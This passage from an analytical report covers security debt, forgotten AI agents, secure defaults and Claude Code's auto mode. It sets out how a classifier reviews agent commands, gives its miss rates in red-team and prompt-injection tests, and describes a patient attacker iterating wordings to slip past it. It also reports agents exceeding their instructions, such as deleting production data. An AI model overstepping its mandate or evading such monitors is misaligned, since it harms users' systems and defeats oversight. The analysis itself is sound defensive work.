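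Security debt also differs from a loan when it is only partly repaid. Repaying half of a loan halves the interest, but if the retailer moves five of the six programs to narrow credentials, the master key must keep working for the sixth, and a thief who steals it gets as much as before. The team does most of the work before it sees any benefit, so a project that loses funding halfway may achieve nothing.

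Finally, some technical debt never needs fixing. If the retailer abandons the order server, nobody will ever have to tidy its code, but the key will keep working until someone revokes it.

### How small shortcuts pile up

Security debt behaves like water in a bath, where the level depends on the tap and the drain together:

open shortcuts next month = open shortcuts now + new ones − fixed ones

Suppose teams at the retailer launch four agents a month, each with a temporary key that grants broad access, and the security team has time to replace three keys a month. The number of temporary keys grows by 12 a year, even though the security team replaces most of them. If it instead replaced a tenth of all outstanding temporary keys each month, the total would level off at 40, because it would then be replacing four a month, as many as are added. If launches doubled, the total would level off at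 80. A company that builds agents faster therefore carries more security debt unless it also replaces keys faster.

Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) draws on scans of 1.6 million applications. The table also includes the previous year's figures from the same report and earlier ones from Veracode (2024). All three editions count known flaws that stay open for more than a year.

| Share with security debt | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
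|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Applications | 42% | 42% | 49% |

In the 2026 edition, 60 percent of organizations had old flaws that were both severe and easy to exploit, up from 50 percent a year earlier. This increase came even though teams fixed flaws slightly faster, closing half within 243 days compared with 252 the year before, and the share of applications with any flaw fell from 80 to 78 percent. Veracode concludes that flaws arrive faster than teams can fix them. It also says companies are testing more thoroughly, so some of the new debt may be old weaknesses that nobody had found before.

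The 82 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts any organization with one old flaw in one application. If debt were spread at random over applications, a company with only three would have an 87 percent chance of having some. The 49 percent figure is more informative because it counts applications. Veracode sells tools for fixing such flaws, and its data cover only software that somebody chose to scan. The data also describe flaws in code, and a scanner may be unable to tell an agent's overbroad key from any other key.

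Veracode's figures show that old flaws are harder to get rid of than new ones. If teams closed flaws at a steady rate, a half-life of 243 days would leave 35 percent open after one year, 12 percent after two and less than 1 percent after five. The actual shares are about 42, 28 and 10 percent. Teams presumably fix the easy ones first and stop tracking the rest.

Security debt doesn't have to keep growing. Ruohonen and colleagues counted how many products and components security flaws affected between 1999 and 2024 at Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system. The counts rose over the period, but the number of products with patched flaws levelled off from about 2016, and they cautiously suggest that the debt may be stabilizing. This is weak evidence, because patched flaws measure the work done rather than the work outstanding. They also observe that much of the debt probably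 began in open-source projects that Red Hat only distributes. Similarly, a company that adopts an agent framework takes on whatever security work its makers postponed.

### Keys that leaked in 2022

GitGuardian counts new leaks each year, and it has also measured how quickly leaked credentials stop working. It retested keys and passwords that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. It reports that nearly 70 percent of them still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 percent in January 2026.

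So about 9 percent of the remaining secrets stopped working in the course of a year. If that rate continued, half of those that worked in January 2025 would still work nearly eight years later:

ln(0.5) / ln(64/70) ≈ 7.7 years

This estimate is extrapolated from a single year's change and is sensitive to rounding. If the true shares were 69.5 and 64.4 percent, the half-life would be about nine years.

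The rate may not hold, either, so eight years may be too short. GitGuardian reports that 77 percent of the secrets leaked in 2025 still work, compared with 70 percent of those from 2024, 66 percent from 2023 and 64 percent from 2022. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 secrets no longer worked, but the share still working was only 13 points lower for the 2022 secrets, which were three years older. As with Veracode's flaws, owners who act tend to act early, and secrets that survive the first year can last a very long time.

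The situation may also be improving slightly. Assuming GitGuardian tested all four groups in January 2026, 66 percent of the 2023 secrets still worked, compared with nearly 70 percent of the 2022 secrets a year earlier, when they were about the same age. However, a secret can also stop working because a service shut down or a customer closed an account, so owners probably revoke fewer secrets than these figures imply.

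### Why nobody revokes the key

Revoking a key usually takes a few clicks, but finding out what will stop working is harder. GitGuardian describes credentials copied into several repositories, build systems and container images, and shared with other teams and suppliers. On the computers infected by the malicious packages of November 2025, each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The company concludes that many teams "do nothing" to avoid breaking anything.

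Leaving the master key in place can look reasonable. Suppose the retailer's security manager thinks that revoking it has a 30 percent chance of causing a $40,000 outage, for an expected cost of $12,000. Leaving it alone for another year has an expected cost of $7,000. If he compares the two each January, he will leave the key alone every time, although revoking it would pay for itself in less than two years. He would also be blamed for an outage the morning he revoked the key, while a theft might happen years later or never.

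He could reduce the risk of an outage by issuing new credentials, moving programs over one at a time, and checking the database's logs to see what still uses the old key. That takes staff time, and the logs may not help if every program uses the same key.

The person who knew the answer has often left. When GitGuardian finds a secret in a public commit, it emails the commit's author, and it sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. But the author may have changed jobs or lack permission to revoke the key. Contractors make this worse because they hold credentials for many clients and sometimes use real ones in prototypes kept in personal accounts. GitGuardian traced 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers associated with 13 consulting firms, and notes that it is hard to tell whose secrets they were.

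### Agents that nobody uses

Agents can outlive their usefulness in the same way. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44 percent had not run in 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections. Of all the agents, 19 percent used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configuration.

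A dormant agent can still do harm. About a quarter of the dormant agents had a web address that would start them on request, without checking who sent it. Suppose the retailer built an agent to handle Christmas returns and forgot about it in January. A stranger who learned the address in June could start it, and it would run with the access it had in December.

The 60-day figure overstates neglect, because some agents run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure excludes those but would still count an agent that prepares the annual accounts. Arrakis's customers may also differ from other companies, and Arrakis gains from an alarming result. Even so, a large share of these agents were probably doing nothing for anyone. The usual defense of broad access doesn't apply to them, because an agent that never runs provides no benefit to weigh against the risk. Its owner could switch it off without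 an outage, but Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says "in most companies nobody owns it".

### Why makers keep old behavior

Tightening a default also gets harder for the makers of agent software the longer people rely on it. In their July 2026 revision, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic client registration, the automatic sign-up that Zhou and colleagues found to be flawed on nearly all the servers they tested. Developers are not supposed to build it into new software, but MCP keeps it as a fallback for login services that don't support the replacement.

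Makers of agent applications keep automatic registration as a fallback because many systems rely on it. In the same study, 46 percent of the servers with OAuth advertised it. If application makers dropped it, anyone connecting to a server with nothing newer would have to enter registration details by hand, and many would give up. They would probably complain to the application's maker, although it was the server's operator who had not upgraded. As long as applications keep the fallback, the operator has little reason to upgrade.

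Supporting old behavior also burdens the makers. A Model Context Protocol proposal for retiring features reports that large implementers, at a meeting in March 2026, called endless support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". The maintainers' design principles describe removing anything from the specification as "nearly impossible". The protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* now sets a minimum of twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal. On that timetable, automatic registration can't be removed before July 2027, and the protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) says that the earliest date only makes a feature eligible for removal.

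A year's notice is a fair compromise, since a sudden change would push some users to stay on an old version and miss other security fixes. In the meantime, the maintainers can make the old method less dangerous, though the security debt remains until they remove it. The July revision also forbids applications from reusing one login service's credentials with another, a rule that Model Context Protocol lists among its smaller changes.

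Requiring a login for remote servers would have been easiest in November 2024, when MCP had no users to disrupt. But nobody knew then whether anyone would adopt it, and the work would have been wasted if the protocol failed.

### Prototypes that die

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari turn that thought into a general defense of debt. A team that takes a shortcut in a prototype has to pay for it later only if the prototype succeeds. In a simplified form, and leaving out the value of any parts that the team could reuse, the shortcut pays when

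S > p × D + t × e

S is what the shortcut saves now, p is the chance that the prototype survives, and D is the cost of the repair if it does. The last term covers security, where t is the number of years the prototype runs and e is the expected loss per year.

Suppose the retailer saves $1,600 by giving a prototype agent the master key, and the agent has a 30 percent chance of staying in use and needing a $3,200 repair later. Ignoring security losses, the shortcut's expected cost is $960, so it is worth taking. But running the prototype for six months with the master key adds $3,500 in expected losses, which makes the shortcut cost more than it saves. A less powerful key with expected losses of $800 a year would add only $400 over those six months. The total would then be $1,360, and the shortcut would again be worth taking.

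Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call debt "toxic" when it costs something whether or not the project survives, and they include passwords and keys written into code. They prove that a toxic shortcut is never better than the same shortcut without the hazard, but this is close to true by definition because they assume that removing the hazard costs nothing. They also concede that a toxic shortcut can beat a fully secure build when the danger is small and the project short. The team can often keep the shortcut and remove the hazard. For example, if the retailer's engineer fills a test database with invented customers, she can give the prototype any key to that database without exposing real customers' data.

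How much this defense covers depends on how many agent prototypes are abandoned, and good figures are scarce. Many of the MCP servers in Padilla's audit disappeared within days, though few of the most dangerous ones did. Of Arrakis's agents, 44 percent had not run for 180 days, which suggests that many projects end without anyone shutting down the agents.

When a shortcut exposes a credential, the security debt can remain after the project ends. In 2025, GitGuardian searched Docker registries (which store container images) that their owners had left open to the internet. About 18 percent had gone offline within weeks, but some of the credentials found in them still worked. A team that abandons a prototype no longer has to clean up its code, but the key keeps working unless someone revokes it.

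If the engineer sets the prototype's key to expire after 90 days, nobody has to remember to revoke it. The key stops working even if the agent has been abandoned, and if the agent is still in use, somebody has to decide what it should be allowed to access.

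## What happens when the secure setting becomes the default

A safeguard that applies until someone removes it, such as the retailer's expiry date, works even if everyone forgets about it. A maker can leave a safer setting for users to find, recommend it during setup, turn it on by default, or make it compulsory. The best figures for comparing these approaches come from two-step login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

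### Two-step login

Few people use two-step login when it is optional. Google introduced it in 2011, and in January 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. Twitter reported 2.3 percent for the second half of 2020. Developers, who know more than most people about stolen passwords, did only somewhat better. In May 2022, GitHub reported that 16.5 percent of its active users used it, as did 6.44 percent of users of npm, its registry of JavaScript packages.

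The effect of a recommendation is harder to measure, because the people who see one usually had the option already. In the organ-donor experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as people who were donors by default. But a reminder that users can dismiss probably achieves less than a form they must complete.

In 2021, Google began to enroll people in two-step verification automatically. By February 2022 it had added more than 150 million accounts, and it reported that break-ins among them had fallen by half. Google had started with accounts that already had a backup way to sign in, so that few people would be locked out. The enrolled accounts were therefore not a random sample.

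During 2023, GitHub required groups of code contributors to set up two-step login by a deadline, and by its own count 95 percent of them did.

| Approach | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Twitter, late 2020 | 2.3% of active accounts |
| Offered | npm, May 2022 | 6.44% of users |
| Offered | GitHub, May 2022 | 16.5% of active users |
| On by default | Google, 2021 to early 2022 | More than 150 million accounts added |
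| Compulsory | GitHub, 2023 | 95% of the contributors who received a deadline |

These groups are too different to compare exactly, but the gap between 16.5 and 95 percent is too large to come only from who was in each group.

Attacks continued despite high adoption. npm had required two-step login from the maintainers of its most important packages since 2022. In September 2025 an attacker sent one maintainer a fake npm support message, collected both his password and his one-time code, and published malicious versions of packages with billions of weekly downloads. Older npm keys for automated publishing also worked without the second step. npm revoked those permanent keys in December 2025 and now limits how long new publishing keys last.

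### Storage, databases and leaked keys

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. After many companies accidentally exposed customer data, Amazon added a switch in 2018 that blocks public access, and since April 2023 it has turned the switch on for every new bucket. Existing buckets kept their old settings. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that the block covered 79 percent of the buckets it examined in 2024, up from 73 percent a year earlier. The share that anyone could read stayed at about 1.5 percent. Some of those buckets presumably hold public websites, and others predate the change.

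MongoDB is a database program that many companies once left open to the internet without a password. In early 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of these databases and demanded ransoms. From version 3.6, released that December, MongoDB accepted connections only from the machine it ran on unless the owner changed the setting. Yet in July 2020 an attacker left ransom notes on about 22,900 exposed databases, nearly half of all MongoDB databases reachable online. The new default did not change existing installations, and the official container image still accepts outside connections, for the same technical reason as OpenClaw's. MongoDB also leaves its login off by default, so an owner who opens the database to another machine has to remember to turn the login on.

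GitHub's check for secrets, push protection, blocks uploads that contain a recognizable key. GitHub made it free for public repositories in 2023 and turned it on by default for uploads to them in early 2024. Developers can override the block by giving a reason. The number of newly leaked secrets still rose in 2025, and no comparison shows how many more there would have been without the check.

All three protections barely inconvenience most users. Few people want a public bucket, and most uploads contain no key. A retailer that needs to open a bucket changes the setting once.

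### Claude Code's move to automated review

Approval prompts are a secure default that interrupts people all day. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but acknowledges that nobody could start a large task and walk away. Auto mode instead gives the approvals to a second model, the classifier. According to jc-aiwiki's copy of the release notes, Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in the week of March 23, 2026. At first only Team customers could use it, and they had to switch it on.

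Suppose the retailer's engineer asks Claude Code to tidy up a change to the order server. The agent reads and edits files in the project folder without review, because she can undo those edits. When it tries to overwrite the history of the shared code, the command goes to the classifier, because she may not be able to undo it. Anthropic gives the classifier her messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, so the classifier judges the command without the agent's arguments for it or any text an attacker planted in those files and pages.

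The classifier first gives a one-word answer and is tuned to block when uncertain. If it blocks a command, it checks the command again with step-by-step reasoning and may allow it. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the engineer has to approve actions herself again.

The second look exists for convenience, to reduce false alarms. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. In a separate test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the first answer alone missed 6.6 percent and the two steps together missed 17 percent. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for about one-twentieth as many false alarms.

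| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March | Optional preview on Team plans |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 19 | No charge for the classifier for Enterprise and API customers, who still had to opt in |
| Late October | Start of rollout as the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By early December | Default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on all plans, from version 2.1.283 |

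The September change removed a small cost that might have put customers off. Anthropic had already stopped charging subscribers for the classifier on August 7, a week before it changed their default.

Large companies are moving more slowly outside Claude Code. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Members also can't permanently approve connected tools that change data unless an administrator allows it. This strict default applies to the kind of access the retailer's customer-service agent has.

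The new default applied to everyone who had never chosen a mode. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a post on a personal blog, Ganglani (2026) argues that teams who updated may have ended up with looser supervision without anyone approving it. That objection is fair for a team that relied on prompts and read them, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a notice at the start of a user's first session under the new default. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though the program offered them the switch once.

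The new default is also looser in one way. Claude Code used to ask before its file tools read anything outside the project folder, but in auto mode it reads without asking, according to Anthropic's *How we approach security*. If the engineer keeps a password file elsewhere on her laptop, the agent can now open it, and only the check on outgoing actions could stop it from sending the password to an outside server.

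In other ways the new mode is stricter than what many users had. It ignores saved rules that allow every shell command or any Python script, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier, and it restores them when the user leaves auto mode. A project's settings file also can't switch on auto mode or turn off prompts in the terminal, so the engineer can't lose her prompts by downloading somebody else's project.

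### Harm and output under automated review

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use from May to June 2026, before the default changed. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

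This is the best production evidence available, but it covers only flagged sessions. Comparing the risk of an ordinary session in each mode also requires knowing how often each mode gets flagged, and Anthropic did not publish those rates. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 manual sessions are flagged, which gives 6.3 serious cases. Auto mode would give 2.4 if its sessions were flagged at the same rate, but 7.2 if they were flagged three times as often. Auto mode becomes riskier per session once its flagging rate is about 2.6 times the manual rate, which is possible because its sessions tend to run longer. Longer sessions also do more work, so auto mode's risk per finished task could still be lower.

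The users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes engineers who choose modes this way, including one at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

The output figure has the same problem. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. These users adopted the mode while it was still optional, and keen users of a coding agent probably produce more in any mode. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes.

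Several tests measured how much danger the classifier misses.

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks built by Apollo Research, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, afterwards | 7% |

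With only 52 cases, the true value behind the 17 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 17 percent is still the most relevant figure for everyday work, because the cases came from real sessions, not designed tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic. The classifier also improved on those attacks, so Anthropic had not simply taught it to recognize particular examples.

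Trajectory Labs, a security company commissioned by Anthropic, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier's effect, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review in general. Against the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and no review, and 5.83 percent succeeded with Codex's own automated review. That is a reduction of more than two-thirds, though OpenAI has since released a newer version.

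### Sandboxes that users have to turn on

A sandbox can reduce prompts without a second model. If the engineer's agent can only reach the project folder and a few approved web addresses, it needn't ask before each command inside those limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. For an engineer who faces a hundred ten-second prompts a day, this would save about 14 minutes, worth $21 in the earlier example.

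Yet users still have to turn on the sandbox in Claude Code, with a command or a line in a settings file. Auto mode does not require it, so even after the default changed, the agent's commands run directly on the engineer's machine unless she turns the sandbox on. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, if the order server's tests need a database on another machine, they will fail inside the sandbox until she adds an exception.

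There is little data on how many users run agents in a sandbox. Anthropic's August announcement gave detailed percentages for saved rules and disabled prompts but none for the sandbox. The closest evidence is the small *AgentWorm* sample, where no configuration file enabled a sandbox, but it covers only one kind of assistant. Codex restricts commands by default, so sandboxing is probably far more common among its users than among people who have to turn it on, but a comparison would also have to count the Codex users who switch to full access.

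OpenClaw's experience suggests that makers should switch on a sandbox for everyone even if it is incomplete, though that incompleteness may be one reason they hesitate. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17 percent of 47 attack scenarios. Shan and colleagues proposed adding a mandatory sandbox. The figure applies to the versions they tested, but it shows how little protection users get when they have to find the stronger settings themselves.

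### Why insecure defaults last longer than secure ones

Changing a setting takes effort, and that effort should protect a strict default as much as a loose one. The difference is in what happens afterwards. An insecure default costs the user nothing on an ordinary day, so she has no occasion to reconsider it. A secure default that gets in her way gives her a reason to remove it every time. She will keep it only if

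n × c × T < s + R

where n is the number of interruptions a day, c is the cost of each, T is the number of days she expects to live with them, s is the effort of switching the protection off, and R is the extra loss that she herself would expect to bear without it.

With a hundred prompts a day at $0.25 each, the left side reaches $25 on the first day, while switching the prompts off takes seconds. R would have to be very large to justify keeping them on. Under auto mode, a hundred actions a day would lead to 0.4 false blocks. Even if each block took her ten seconds, the cost would be $0.10 a day, or $25 over a working year. Usually the agent finds another way and she loses no time.

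The older cases mostly fit the pattern that secure defaults last when they cause little inconvenience. Google chose accounts for which the second step would be easy, Amazon's block rarely interferes with people's work, and GitHub's check interrupts people only when it finds a key. Claude Code's prompts interrupted people constantly, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. Gusto adopted auto mode because the prompts were pushing its engineers to skip the checks. MongoDB's container image fits too, because programs outside the container can't use the database if it accepts only local connections.

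The pension studies are a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Automatic enrollment took 3 percent of people's pay, which is not a small cost, and most of them stayed in. But the money was deducted before their pay reached their accounts, so nothing interrupted them. Whether people keep a protection seems to depend on how often it interrupts them, rather than on its total cost.

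Compulsory protection avoids the problem because users can't switch it off, but it can still push them toward whatever the rule doesn't cover, as happened with npm's permanent keys for automated publishing. A company can also make a default compulsory for its own staff. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used administrator-controlled settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, who can still choose another mode unless the company forbids it.

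The share of Claude Code users who left auto mode after August 14, and which mode they chose instead, would decisively test the argument. A switch to manual approval would mean that they found the classifier too loose, and a switch to no checks at all would mean that they found even a protection that takes little effort too burdensome. Anthropic announced the change a week before it took effect, so the announcement could not include these figures.

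### Three objections to automated review

Wang and colleagues argue that no model can replace the user's own judgment. In April 2026 they wrote that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and they took this as evidence that the approach didn't work. That evidence is out of date, because Claude Code's default has changed and two of the 21 products, Claude Code and Codex, now offer automated review. Wang and colleagues also argue that a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the user would allow, and that a better model can't supply the missing information.

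Anthropic's own account of the classifier's mistakes supports them. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the shared history. Customers have responded by setting some of their own limits. Engineers at Garner Health and the autonomous driving company Nuro want to approve anything the agent sends to another person. The retailer could do the same, letting the classifier handle commands while a person approves any email to a customer.

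Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the model that reviews it. Withholding file contents and web pages from the classifier blocks the most direct route, but then the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a database name in a reliable place or made it up.

How auto mode compares with human review depends on who is reviewing. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action. The paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and the classifier would have allowed only six of those. Adding their review to the classifier would barely have improved the result, though the testers had nothing at stake.

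A second objection is that a default shared by everyone fails for everyone at once. If an attacker planted the same dangerous command where 1,000 users' agents would find it, and those users answered prompts like the paid testers, about 864 would approve it. The classifier would give nearly the same result on every machine, so a miss rate of 11 percent would mean roughly an 11 percent chance that all 1,000 users were hit and an 89 percent chance that none were. The average would be 110 users.

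That average assumes the attacker picks a command at random. A patient attacker can install Claude Code and try different wordings until one gets through, which exposes all 1,000 machines. In the worst case, the classifier does slightly worse than inattentive people. Users who read carefully would do much better, and they would fail at different moments, which limits the damage and makes it more likely that somebody raises the alarm.

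Different checks also tend to miss different things. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share add-ons. Three scanning tools looked for malicious add-ons. More than 80 percent of the flagged add-ons were flagged by only one tool, and 0.69 percent by all three. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, but an ecosystem that relied on one scanner would have no other scanner to catch what it missed.

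A central check is easier to repair than a million people's habits, though. When Apollo found successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier for all its users. Anthropic has also planned for outages, so new sessions start with manual prompts if auto mode becomes unavailable. Since November, according to Anthropic, customers who connect through their own gateway or have switched off usage reporting get a prompt or a refusal when the server can't check a command, instead of the command running unchecked.

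The third objection is that Anthropic has a financial interest in its agents running longer, because customers who pay by usage then buy more and subscribers have more reason to stay. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Almost every favorable figure above comes from Anthropic or from a company it hired.

A smaller change is the clearest sign of such pressure. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that continued by itself if a user had not answered a question within 60 seconds (Alders 2026, *Claude Code*). The release notes collected in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* show that Anthropic made this behavior opt-in two version numbers later. Treating a user's silence as permission to continue is the kind of insecure default that vendors are tempted to ship.

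In September, Anthropic handled a similar problem more safely. When Claude Code asks about a dangerous deletion in auto mode and nobody answers for two minutes, it now refuses the deletion and lets the agent look for another way. The session continues, so the vendor still gets its long run. The interests of vendor and user can coincide here, because long runs depend on people trusting the agent unattended, and an agent that destroyed databases would soon lose that trust. But a vendor would notice a fall in usage long before it noticed a slight rise in leaked files, so somebody without a stake in the product should repeat the production comparison.

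### Rules about defaults

Governments have begun to regulate what makers ship, though few rules mention agents. US guidance is voluntary, though a buyer can write it into a contract. Zheng and colleagues describe joint advice in which six authorities, including the US agencies CISA and NSA and Australia's cyber security center, urged organizations to adopt agents carefully and recommended security practices. In February 2026, NIST proposed a project on giving agents their own identities and permissions through existing standards such as OAuth.

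Britain enforces a narrow rule on default passwords. Since April 29, 2024, makers of consumer devices that connect to a network must give each device its own password or have the owner set one. An inspector can check this by comparing two new devices. The rule covers devices such as cameras and routers but not software sold on its own, so it would not apply to an agent framework or to the retailer's order server.

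The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires products with digital elements to protect against unauthorized access and to reach the market "with a secure by default configuration", unless a product is tailored to a business customer who agrees otherwise. The act entered into force in December 2024. Makers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 11, 2026, but the duty on defaults applies only from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers change them substantially.

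The act covers software as well as hardware, so an agent that a company sells for installation on customers' computers should fall under it. Other agents may not:

- A service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers is generally outside the act, unless a covered product needs it to work.
- An agent that the retailer builds for its own use is not placed on the market, so the act doesn't regulate its settings.
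- Open-source software that people supply without any commercial activity is exempt, which leaves out many of the frameworks and example servers that developers copy.

A company that sells a product built on an exempt framework is still responsible for that product's defaults, so it has a reason to add a login if the framework lacks one, or to choose a stricter framework.

The act requires makers to ship a secure setting, but it does not require users to keep it. It also doesn't specify which setting counts as secure for an agent, so makers must decide from a risk assessment. Manual approval looks stricter on paper than automated review, so a regulator who judged security by the number of approval prompts would push makers back toward manual approval, the default that a quarter of Claude Code sessions were skipping.
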